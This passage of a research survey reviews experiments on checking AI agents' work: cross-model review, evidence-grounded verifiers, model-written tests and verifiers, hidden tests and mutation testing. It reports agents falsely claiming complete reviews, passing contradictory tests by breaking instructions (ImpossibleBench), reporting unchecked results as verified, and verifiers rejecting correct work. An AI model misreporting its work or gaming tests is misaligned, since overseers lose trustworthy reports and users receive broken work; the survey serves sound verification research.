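The records behind the main comparison have serious gaps. No raw output survives from the Opus reviews, because the session that ran them copied the results into files, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. In one run of self-review, 92% of the findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run and describes the remaining Opus records as unverified. The matching program may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because it compares findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of the 30 Opus reviews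 in the best run were in English. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that can read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer files, but it could still have had access to them.

The artifacts and the Opus baselines come from Song's earlier preprints, which have not been peer-reviewed. Song added to the new paper in response to a public review of its first version. Song also repeated the comparison on public data from another benchmark, where a mixed pair found only 0.5 points more errors than two reviews by one model (95% interval −1.2 to 2.2). These data differ too much from those in the original experiment to settle whether its larger gain is real.

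### A different model that caught fewer faults

Sion and April registered two hypotheses before their main experiment: that a verifier in a fresh context would detect more planted faults than the generator's own tests, and that changing the verifier's provider would alter detection. The table shows what each set of tests drew on, how many of the 46 faults it detected, averaged over the three services, and the typical cost of each verifier for one run of one service.

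| Who wrote the tests | What they could see | Faults detected | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | Specification, sample tests and its own program | 85.1% | – |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5 | Specification only | 90.6% | 67,000 |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5 | Specification and program | 93.7% | 76,000 |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5 | Specification first, then program | 95.4% | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | Specification first, then program | 85.1% | 70,000 |

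The result supported the first hypothesis. The fresh verifier in the fourth row did better than the generator's tests on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on 34. But besides having a fresh context, it spent additional tokens on testing alone, and it received up to six altered copies of the program that its tests had failed to catch, so that it could write more tests. The generator had no such help. The verifier that saw only the specification didn't receive the altered copies either, and it still detected 90.6% of the faults, so part of the gain probably doesn't depend on those copies.

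The baseline was also the generator's own tests, rather than tests from a verifier that shared the generator's context. To isolate the effect of context, the researchers could have asked the generator to write a second set of tests in its original conversation, with the same instructions, budget and altered programs. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the ten-point gain came from a fresh context or from a second, more thorough round of testing.

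Changing the verifier's provider made detection worse. The fresh Sonnet verifier caught thirteen faults more often than GPT-5.5 did, and GPT-5.5 caught none more often than Sonnet. Sonnet missed one fault in the equipment-loan service in all five runs, and GPT-5.5 never caught it either. GPT-5.5 used a little over half as many tokens as Sonnet, so it may have tested less thoroughly. However, it was less likely to block correct work. After Sion and April repaired a defect in their test runner, the Sonnet verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, and the GPT-5.5 verifier's in none. GPT-5.5 could therefore be the better choice for a developer whose work is delayed by each false rejection, despite its lower detection rate.

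### Why the two results seem to clash

Song's experiment seems to favour a different model over a fresh context, while Sion and April's seems to favour the reverse. The results conflict partly because the experiments used the other model differently. Song added a GPT-5.4 review to an Opus review and counted an error as found if either reviewer found it. An added reviewer cannot lower that count, even if it is the weaker of the two. Sion and April replaced one verifier with another, so a weaker replacement lowered the count. They did not measure how many faults the two verifiers would catch together, but the Sonnet verifier missed so few that GPT-5.5 could have added little.

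In both experiments, the more capable reviewer also did better. Working from the artifact alone, GPT-5.4 found an average of 39.8% of Song's planted errors, compared with 27.1% for Opus. In the other experiment, Sonnet 5.5 had the higher detection rate. A developer could have predicted which model would help from the detection rates alone, without any theory of independence.

The experiments also set different tasks, and a model's ability varies with the material. Song's reviewers only read the artifacts, while Sion and April's verifiers wrote tests that the researchers ran. On Song's ten code artifacts, the closest match to Sion and April's services, Opus had the highest F1, at 40.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the original request and 29.8% without it. With the request, GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors in code than Opus did, but it also reported more problems that matched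 none of them. Its clearest advantage was on tutorials, where it scored about 41% and Opus scored 24.5%. The two experiments therefore agree more closely on code than they do in their headline figures.

Neither experiment can separate a verifier's ability from its independence, because each used only one generator and so filled in only one column of the crossed table. In the example with models A and B, A accepts 80% of A's wrong answers and B accepts 50% of them. Those figures alone don't show whether A is especially likely to accept its own errors or is just a worse verifier. Running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 as a generator too, and having both models check its work, would fill in the missing column.

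The test would also need to use errors that the generators made themselves. In Sion and April's study, the faults came from the researchers and from two other companies' models, and in Song's study, Opus inserted the errors on instruction. Jin and colleagues found the own-model effect on models' own mistakes, but nobody has yet run their test on capable coding agents.

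## Experiments on giving the verifier outside evidence

Huang and colleagues (2023) and Kamoi and colleagues (2024) reported that language models rarely correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Newer results mostly agree. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, five rounds of checking and revising fixed fewer than 6% of the wrong answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Rahman and colleagues of 2,518 agent runs, in which the agents rarely caught their own errors. But recent models do better when they can check their answers against the files and data behind them, as Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 did in the *VeriHarness* experiments.

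### Four kinds of evidence

A verdict is more independent when it is based on an observation that the generator neither wrote nor selected. The table lists four kinds of evidence that meet this condition to different degrees. Its examples come from the payment case, where the server charges customers twice if they log in again and retry a payment.

| What the verifier uses | In the payment case | What it can reveal | What it can still miss |
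|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's report | The statement that all tests passed | Contradictions within the report | Anything the report omits or gets wrong |
| The source the generator used | The log of the generator's test run | Tests that failed or never ran | Cases the generator never tested |
| A fresh observation | A new test that logs in again, retries and reads the server's records | A second charge in those records | Charges the server fails to record |
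| A separate source | The card processor's ledger | Charges missing from the server's records | Errors that both sources share |

The test runner wrote the log, but the generator chose the tests and did not include a retry after a new login, so the log has no result for that case. Signing the log would expose tampering, which Ghanem and Al-Bander's evidence grades address, but it would not add the missing test.

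The best kind of evidence depends on the error. If the generator misread a document, the verifier can catch the mistake by reading the same document. If the document itself is wrong, the verifier needs another source that wasn't copied from the first. For example, if a server sends the wrong amount to a card processor, the processor's ledger will match the server's records, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

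In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses new screenshots to check agents that operate applications through the screen. If a user asks an agent to postpone a briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight booking must stay as it is. After the agent reports that it has finished, a separate verifier that sees none of the agent's reasoning checks the screenshots for both conditions before the task is closed. It also looks for visible evidence that the agent made the change, because an agent could otherwise do nothing and claim credit for a value that was already there. The verifier can still miss damage that the screen doesn't show, or damage to a record that nobody listed for protection.

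### Access to evidence and how the verifier uses it

In the *VeriHarness* experiments, a generator attempted each task ten times, and a verifier running on the same model chose the best attempt. The tasks came from five benchmarks of office and programming work. The verifier first compared the attempts and, where their claims differed, checked those claims against the source files. In a separate context, it looked for errors in the claims all the attempts shared. In a third context, it used both sets of findings to choose an attempt and revise it.

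Agreement among the attempts was weak evidence that they were right. When all ten of Opus 4.8's attempts at a banking, law or consulting task agreed on a value, it was wrong by the benchmark's rubric 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%. Voting can't fix an error that all the attempts share. In the paper's worked example, three attempts all give a company's revenue in US dollars, but the source's metadata give the currency as euros.

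Choosing an attempt this way raised the average score by 4.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.1 points for Opus 4.8, compared with a single attempt. Revising the chosen attempt increased the gains to 6.2 and 6.4 points. Majority voting produced only modest gains, as did judging the attempts by reading them.

Access to evidence explains only part of this improvement. A simpler verifier with the same model, files and tools, but without the three-part procedure, achieved about half of the gain from selection, or roughly 2 points. Methods that only read the attempts also achieved some gain, so access alone probably contributed less than those 2 points. The full system also used a library of checking instructions that people had written, such as testing whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. Some of the remaining gain may therefore come from human knowledge of how reports go wrong.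 But the procedure and the library also help the verifier make better use of the files, so their contribution can't be fully separated from that of access.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, also found that access is not enough. They used 100 runs in which an Opus 4.8 agent handled requests such as "audit my subscriptions" in a simulated store of personal data. People had judged the runs against 2,586 criteria in total and found about 30% unmet. Five verifiers then judged the same criteria.

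The researchers' own verifier, Sauron, requires a source for every claim it uses. An investigator, which is a model with search tools, proposes a claim and cites a location in the final state of the data or in the execution record, which logs what the agent did and what its tools returned. A separate checker retrieves the content at that location. If the claim is about an exact value, a program compares the two. If it needs interpretation, a model judges it after seeing only the claim and the retrieved passage. The system accepts a verdict only if the claims that pass this check support it. In one run, the agent's saved report listed Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48.

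The table shows the results when every verifier ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. F1 is the measure from Song's experiment, but here the errors a verifier should find are unmet criteria.

| Verifier | Reads the final state | Reads the execution record | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Yes | Yes | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Yes | No | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Yes | No | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | No | No | 0.65 | $76 |
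| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | Yes | 0.52 | $235 |

Autorubric, which read only the agent's response, did poorly, but Agent-as-a-Judge did even worse with access to both sources. Sauron wrongly passed about 3% of the unmet criteria, and Gandalf about 6%. Extra computation probably doesn't explain that difference, because Sauron cost 23% less than Gandalf and used fewer than half as many input tokens.

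Sauron's access to the execution record is a more plausible explanation. Its lead over Gandalf was largest on criteria about how the agent had worked, where it scored 0.97 to Gandalf's 0.90, compared with 0.96 to 0.93 on criteria about the outcome. In a separate test, Sanayei and colleagues planted failures in 637 runs, paired each with a clean version, and gave Gandalf and Autorubric the full record as well. Sauron still did better than both, detecting 97% of the planted failures and flagging 2% of the clean runs, so checking claims against their sources seems to help even when every verifier has the record. But every verifier also received the list of criteria, about 26 per run, so the experiment doesn't test whether a verifier would notice a requirement missing from that list.

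### Records of a run and the state it left behind

A log can show that an agent issued a command without showing that the command had the intended effect. The verifier in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets, for each requirement, the weakest kind of evidence that can settle it. "Record" evidence comes from the logged tool calls, and "world" evidence from checking the files and environment that the agent left behind. A record can't settle a requirement that needs world evidence, and if the whole outcome rests on records, the verdict is "unverified". A model derives the requirements from the task without seeing the generator's account, so the generator can't narrow the goal to passing the tests it was given.

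The researchers tested Agent-as-a-Verifier on 89 command-line tasks with five recorded runs each. The verifier had to identify a run that passed the benchmark's tests, and its choice mattered only on the 36 tasks that had both passing and failing runs. It received credit on 30 of them. A method that only read the transcripts, using the same model (GPT-5.6 Luna), received credit on 24. The strongest published version of that method, which used a different model, had scored about 28.

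The scoring rule favours Agent-as-a-Verifier because when several runs tie for first place, a verifier gets credit if any of them passes. A verifier that gave every run the same verdict would therefore get credit on all 36 tasks. Agent-as-a-Verifier ranks runs mainly by five possible verdicts, so ties are likely, while the transcript method produces decimal scores, which rarely tie. The size of the real advantage depends on how many of the 30 credits came from ties.

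The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of outside evidence from the effect of extra work. Agent-as-a-Verifier divides the job among six model roles and runs commands to check each requirement, while the transcript method only scores text. To isolate the value of outside evidence, researchers would have to give the same six roles the same budget but let them read only the transcripts.

Some kinds of grounding add almost no computation. In a pilot study, Afoud and Wu used small programs to check a model's answers to questions that needed several searches. One program tested whether the answer appeared anywhere in the text the search tools had returned. The versions without verification answered none of the questions, and the best verified version answered eight out of ten. Programs made eight of the nine observed corrections, and a model acting as judge made the other. But the pilot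 covered only 47 runs on five questions, with a small model. The verified versions also had rules that stopped the agent from repeating actions, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Fields that the agent cannot write

Suppose an agent may open a credit account only with the customer's consent, and a program checks for consent by reading a field called `customer_consent_logged`. If the agent can set that field, the program is only reading the agent's own claim, even though it looks like an objective check. Rhodes (2026) mentions this field in *Not Self-Decidable* to explain why rules for agents can look easier to automate than they are.

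Rhodes proposes a procedure for deciding which rules a program can check. Several models must first agree that a fixed check can settle the rule. A proposed check must then pass three tests:

1. It reads only fields that the agent cannot write.
2. Its verdict responds when someone changes those fields.
3. Its verdict stays the same when someone rewords the record without changing the facts.

In the consent example, the check could read a timestamp that a separate signing service writes when the customer signs. The agent could no longer fake consent by setting a field. The timestamp would not show whether the customer had understood the terms, so a rule that required informed consent would still need a judge.

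The tests are necessary because models make the same mistakes about which rules a program can check. Rhodes asked four models from three developers to classify conditions from an operating agent's rules. The models wrongly classified between 29% and 71% of the 24 conditions that required judgment as checkable by a fixed procedure. When all four agreed that a condition was checkable, they were right 83% of the time. The figure was 97% on regulatory text, where the models erred in different directions.

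Before adopting the three tests, Rhodes tried a more obvious one, agreement with another model acting as a reference judge. Agreement ranged from 30% to 77% across the groups of conditions Rhodes compared, but the groups with more agreement did not have a larger share of conditions that a fixed check could settle. A judge that shares the panel's blind spot can approve the panel's mistakes. The percentages are approximate because a model also supplied the correct labels for the real rules. The three tests rejected most of the conditions the panel had wrongly admitted, but they also reduced the number of rules the system could check automatically.

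### Tools that return wrong values

Evidence that the generator can't alter may still be wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) introduced one fault into the tools that agents were using and recorded whether the agents reported a problem. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, worked on 24 tasks, such as travel booking and share trading. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others made the tool return a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

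Agents flagged 91.3% of the explicit errors but only 58.8% of the wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly. If such unrelated reports were just as common in the wrong-value trials, the wrong value itself prompted a report in only about 44% of the trials without an unrelated report. Further instructing two of the models to check every tool result did not improve detection, and their rate for wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

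Models with extended reasoning detected fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts, by 9.3 points on average. They changed their next action more often but completed no more tasks. The difference was clearest in the Qwen pair and uncertain in the DeepSeek pair, so it may not hold for reasoning models in general.

These agents were doing a task, and a dedicated verifier might be more alert. Kraishan cites an earlier experiment in which models were asked to judge a single tool output, and a short warning did help them detect errors. But even an alert verifier would need evidence that could reveal the error. In Kraishan's experiment, the fault occurred only once per trial, so repeating the call would have returned the correct value. Comparing the agent's answer with the log would have missed the error, because the log contained the same wrong value. If the fault were permanent, as with a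 database that always returns an old balance, repeating the call would not help either, and the verifier would need a separate source.

### Evidence that the verifier never reads

A verifier with access to the right files may not open them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sets of files to review. In most of the five tasks, the agent acted as a verifier, for example by auditing a billing service for security faults or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

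In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The measure was lenient, because a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line that appeared in no other file. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The final report alone would therefore have misled a reader in about four out of five incomplete reviews.

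The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the lines needed to identify them, but only 1.8% when they had not. Therefore, in most cases where an agent missed a defect, it had not read all the evidence. In the other 16.8% of cases in the first group, agents had seen the evidence but failed to recognise or report the defect, which better access cannot fix.

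Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was unfinished. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents led them to open more files but did not make their reports reliable. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap.

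Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough review, and simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work. They measured coverage from the text that tools returned to the agent, without relying on the agent's account. A developer could measure a verifier's coverage the same way and reject any verdict based on an incomplete review.

Agents can also read the evidence and ignore it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, or 72%, something in the run contradicted the error before the failure. In 60 of those, no agent acted on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

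The sample contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents avoid failure by using contradictory evidence. Claude annotated the runs, and the researchers have no measure of how well its annotations agree with those of humans. Claude judged that an independent verifier reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the tasks with such a verifier, so nobody knows how many of those errors it would have caught.

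## Experiments on tests and checking programs written by models

An executable check removes one cause of error that a generator and a verifier can share, because the verifier no longer judges the result itself. But someone still has to choose the inputs and write the oracle, the part of a test that defines the correct result. In the payment case, the generator tied each key to a login session. If it had also written a test for a retry after a new login, the test would probably have required two charges, and the server would have passed by charging twice.

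### What a test can settle

Sion and April describe four gaps between what people want from software and what it does in production. The table applies them to the payment server.

| Gap | What it separates | Example | What can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people want and the specification | The specification doesn't mention refunds | A person's review of what the software must do |
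| Conformance | The specification and the program | The server ties the key to the session instead of the user | Checks based on the specification |
| Evaluation | The tests the generator can see and the specification | The visible tests never retry a payment after a new login | Tests that the generator can't see |
| Model | The assumed environment and production | Several copies of the server handle retries at once, but the tests run only one | Evidence from production |

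Tests can't close even the conformance gap, only narrow it, because they sample a few of the possible inputs and their oracles can be wrong. In Sion and April's main experiment, 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests wrongly failed a correct program, depending on the verifier. Most of these tests required behavior that the specification leaves open, such as accepting passwords with characters that the system can't encode.

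The software that runs the tests can fail too. Sion and April's test runner called every test function without arguments, so one common type of test failed on all programs, even correct ones. Of the 323 verifier tests they first counted as invalid, 282 failed because of this defect. In one run, the generator reported the problem and left its program unchanged.

### Tests written after the code

A model that has just read a wrong program often writes tests that accept its errors. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), tests that models wrote after faulty code had a fault detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than that of tests they wrote independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote many more tests that accepted the bug and failed the correction when they were given buggy code than when they were given the corrected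 version. Only 2.98% of the tests written from buggy code exposed the bug. Reasoning models wrote more tests that accepted the bug when given buggy code, but also more useful tests when given corrected code, which suggests that they follow the given code more closely than other models do.

Sion and April found that their verifier detected slightly more planted faults when it could read the program than when it saw only the specification. But the program it read was correct, so the tests had no error to copy.

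Tests can also miss errors because they are too weak. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined agents that wrote solvers for finite element analysis, a numerical method that engineers use to calculate stresses in structures. The agents' own tests most often left out relevant cases, such as certain shapes or loads, or relied on general consistency checks that a wrong solver can also pass. In 4.4% of cases, the tests' tolerances were too loose to catch meaningful errors. One agent's tests passed even though its solver failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

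Giving the model a written description of the intended behaviour helps somewhat. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that oracles based on such a description improved fault detection, but people still had to review the tests.

Models may anticipate other models' mistakes better than they anticipate human ones. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that model-written tests missed a much larger share of the bugs in human-written programs than in model-written ones. It attributes the gap to tests that mirror the models' own patterns of error, though the human bugs may also have been subtler. In either case, a test suite's performance on model-written code is a poor guide to its performance on human-written code.

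### A solution and a check with the same error

The following example adapts a problem from *AMTFV* (2026), which describes a system for checking mathematical answers with symbolic algebra. A chocolate bar costs c dollars, and a vanilla bar costs 2 dollars more. What do five chocolate bars and three vanilla bars cost?

The right answer is 5c + 3(c + 2), or 8c + 6. Suppose a model misreads "2 dollars more" as "twice as much". It computes 5c + 3(2c) and answers 11c. It then writes a program to check the answer. The program sets the price of a vanilla bar to 2c, subtracts the answer from the total and simplifies the result:

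5c + 3(2c) − 11c = 0

The check passes. The program's algebra is flawless, but it repeats the misreading.

If another model reads only the problem and sets the price of a vanilla bar to c + 2, its program computes

11c − (8c + 6) = 3c − 6

This isn't zero for every c, so the check fails. It is zero when c is 2, because a vanilla bar then costs 4 dollars under either reading, so a check that tested only c = 2 would have accepted the wrong answer.

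Alwani and Wang's *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning* measures how often such checks fail on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. When one model wrote both the solution and the checks, the false acceptance rate was 13.8% overall, rising from 1.4% at the easiest level to 30.8% at the hardest. If the rate is a share of accepted answers, it would rise somewhat even if the checks were equally good at every level, because the model gets more of the hard problems wrong.

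Their alternative, X-SGRV, uses a large model from a different family, which reads only the problem and writes a program that checks an answer. A filter tries to remove programs that would accept wrong answers, and several models must agree before the system accepts an answer. On 498 of the MATH-500 problems, it accepted 171 answers, all of them correct (95% interval for accuracy 97.9% to 100%). It did not accept the other 327, about two thirds of the total.

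This result doesn't establish how much the checking model's different family contributed, because that model was also large and never saw the solution, and the system added a filter and a vote. Alwani and Wang also found that the solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reproduce 54.6% of MATH-500 word for word, so it had probably seen many of the problems in training. On competition problems published after the solver's training, X-SGRV accepted only 3% to 12% of answers. Those answers were still right, but 12% of the 125 problems in one set is only 15 answers, and 15 right answers out of 15 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 78%. When X-SGRV accepted the same share of answers as Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, a model trained to score steps of reasoning, the two performed equally well on these problems, so running code had no clear advantage there over a good model's judgment.

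A correct checking program is also of little use if a model gives it the wrong question. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes an agent that split problems into steps and checked each step with SymPy, a symbolic algebra program. The checker passed all 42 of its own tests, but the agent solved only 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while a model without the checker solved all 20 every time. The paper attributes most of the variation to how the model split up the problems. The checker did catch some errors, such as a discriminant the model gave as 16m + 12 instead of 8m − 4.

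### Verifiers that reject correct work

When models write complete verifiers for agents' work, the more common error is rejecting correct work, rather than the false acceptance discussed so far. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 222 tasks from existing benchmarks that involve calling software tools, changing the state of an application or repairing code. For each task, a model had the instructions and the environment, and it had to write a program that passes every valid solution and fails every invalid one. The researchers ran these programs on 4,993 hidden cases. The 1,566 valid cases include alternative ways of doing each task, and the 3,427 invalid ones include ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool a verifier.

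The generated verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones, depending on the model. The table gives the results for six of the 19 models, averaged over tasks.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
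| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% |

For the nine models with detailed records, 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every case for their task, valid or not. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything. The rest rejected few valid solutions.

These verifiers also inflate the share of invalid solutions rejected, since a program that always returns "fail" rejects every invalid solution. If 32% of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers reject everything, the 94.6% rejection rate in the table corresponds to about 92% on the remaining tasks. New attempts can't help on the other 32% of tasks, because no solution will pass.

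### Why the checks are too strict

A generator needs to find only one valid solution, but a verifier has to accept all of them. The writer of a verifier can easily mistake a feature of one solution for a requirement of the task. In one of Yin and colleagues' banking tasks, an agent had to submit a credit-card application and record why a customer was closing an account. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that lookup, so the verifier rejected them all. In a shopping task, another verifier identified office items using a list of keywords that didn't cover headphones, so it counted two items instead of three and rejected every valid solution.

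The agents had tested their verifiers before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty ones in detail. In eight cases, the agent's trial solutions happened to satisfy the verifier's unnecessary condition. One verifier for a Django framework repair rejected changes to certain files that a valid repair could edit, but the agent's trial repair edited a different file. The trials reflected the same mistaken assumption as the verifier, just as the payment server's tests could repeat the generator's misreading. In the other eight cases, the agent never got any valid solution to pass and submitted the verifier anyway. The researchers chose these 16 to explain failures, so the even split doesn't indicate how common each cause is.

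More reasoning made little difference overall. When GPT-6 Astra ran at high effort instead of low, the combined score (the two rates in the table added together, minus 100) rose by 0.5 points in one agent tool and fell by 1.3 in another. High-effort agents used up their allowance of 20 trial runs far more often. In the first tool, they did so in 77 of 127 cases, compared with 4 at low effort. The agents often used the trial runs to explore the task and had none left to test the finished verifier.

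A developer who already has a correct program can find over-strict checks by running them on it. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) did this with assertions that a model had written from chip design specifications. Of the 167 assertions that reached this stage, 71 qualified and 86 failed on a correct design. Many of these false alarms arose because the documentation contradicted the design, and one such contradiction produced 31 of them. This method can't be used for a new program, because there is no correct version to run the checks on.

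People also tend to trust a verifier when it rejects a model's work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study in which agents rebuilt old software, reports 28 defects in its verifiers. Of these, 24 made a verifier reject correct work and two made it accept wrong work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. They found one of the defects only because three models produced identical logs that differed from the oracle's. A worked example in the specification agreed with the models' logs, which was evidence that the models had not shared a mistake.

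### Veritas

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on VerifierBench, tried to make generated verifiers more reliable by guiding the agent that writes them. In both projects, the agent writes the verifier before any attempt at the task exists and without a reference solution. This keeps a generator's wrong program from influencing the checks and so prevents the copying seen in tests written after the code, but the VerifierBench results show that the checks can still be too strict.

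Veritas therefore adds three aids:

1. A list states what evidence the verifier will have when it runs. If a change can be checked in the final state of the environment, that state overrides anything the agent wrote about it.
2. A library of 19,603 rules supplies requirements that a task may leave unstated, such as confirming a refund with the customer before issuing it.
3. Nine principles tell the agent how to write checks. For example, each check should be as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong.

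Zhang and colleagues compared the verifiers' verdicts with those of the official verifiers, after excluding tasks and cases where they found the official verdict unreliable. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance in the same way as the similarity score of Goel and colleagues, and counted a missing verdict as an error. All the tools in the table ran on the model GLM-5.2.

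| Benchmark | Best of seven general agent tools | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas did best on all four benchmarks, but the margins are modest and most come from a single run. The researchers had also used the first two benchmarks to develop the system. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GLM-5.2, OpenAI's Codex tool did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where they could be compared.

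On τ²-bench, removing the nine principles lowered κ from 0.787 to 0.250, well below the 0.563 that the same agent tool reached with none of the three aids. Without advice on how loose a check should be, the agent used the extra information to write more checks, and these rejected more correct work. Even with the principles, Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. Zhang and colleagues found that official verifiers tend instead to accept wrong work.

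### When the generator can see the tests

Tests written by somebody else avoid a shared misreading, but they lose some of their value if the generator works until they pass. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this loss on 30 tasks that ranged from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task has visible tests that check features one at a time, and hidden tests that combine the same features without adding any requirement. Their measure is

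gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, whatever model they used. In Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, the average gap was still 43 to 48 points. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Weaker models had larger gaps.

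Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. In one database task, an agent's program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because a query that joined two tables couldn't pass its columns to the code that grouped them.

The hidden tests are also harder, so an agent that can't combine the features will have a gap even if it never tries to exploit the tests. Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features to the visible set to see whether agents would do better. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points in the database task but rose by 25 points for a C compiler. The first agent could apparently combine the features once the tests required it, while the second struggled with the larger set of requirements.

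Choosing among several programs by their scores on visible tests can lead to worse results on hidden tests. In the compiler task, the search procedure rejected a program that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones in favor of one that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Programs written by newer models don't always fail hidden tests after passing the visible ones. In Sion and April's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5's programs passed every visible and hidden test in all 15 runs. But these programs were services with only ten requirements each and precise specifications. In *FeatureArc*, nearly half the stages that passed the agents' own tests failed the hidden ones.

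In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made tests conflict with the specification by changing an expected result or adding a test that contradicted another. They told agents to follow the specification, so an agent could pass only by violating its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the code-repair tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short programming problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

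The wording of the instructions had a large effect on short problems. GPT-5's rate on those with contradictory tests fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the code-repair tasks, stricter wording lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. Allowing the agent to end the task by asking for human help lowered it further, to 9%, and lowered the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

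### Withholding the tests

A generator can't tailor its program to a test it can't see. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the share of impossible tasks that agents passed fell to almost zero. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found a similar benefit for verifiers that reward models during training. A verifier that inspected each program's return value accepted 26 of 100 wrong programs, but accepted none after the researchers added hidden tests.

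But hiding the tests also lowered agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks, because the agents lost useful feedback. There was a similar trade-off in letting agents who could see the tests submit their work several times. On average, this raised the share of ordinary repair tasks solved from 80% to 83%, and the share of contradictory ones passed from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest read-only tests as a compromise. These restored performance on ordinary tasks but did not stop every violation.

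Sion and April's compromise is to return only the inputs on which a program fails, but this still reveals part of the hidden suite each time. After many rounds, a developer would need new tests to know whether the program works in general. Hidden tests can also be stricter than the specification. In a pilot with 20 short programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed the hidden tests on one, where the tests required a particular result for negative inputs that the specification didn't cover.

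### Mutation testing

A test suite may pass only because it is too weak to catch errors. Mutation testing measures this by making small changes to a program and running the tests on each altered copy, or mutant. The suite detects a mutant if any test fails. In the payment case, one mutant might skip the lookup of the idempotency key, and the generator's test would detect it because the customer would be charged twice within a session. Another mutant might charge one cent too much. A test that only counts charges would miss it, which would show the developer that the tests should also check the amount.

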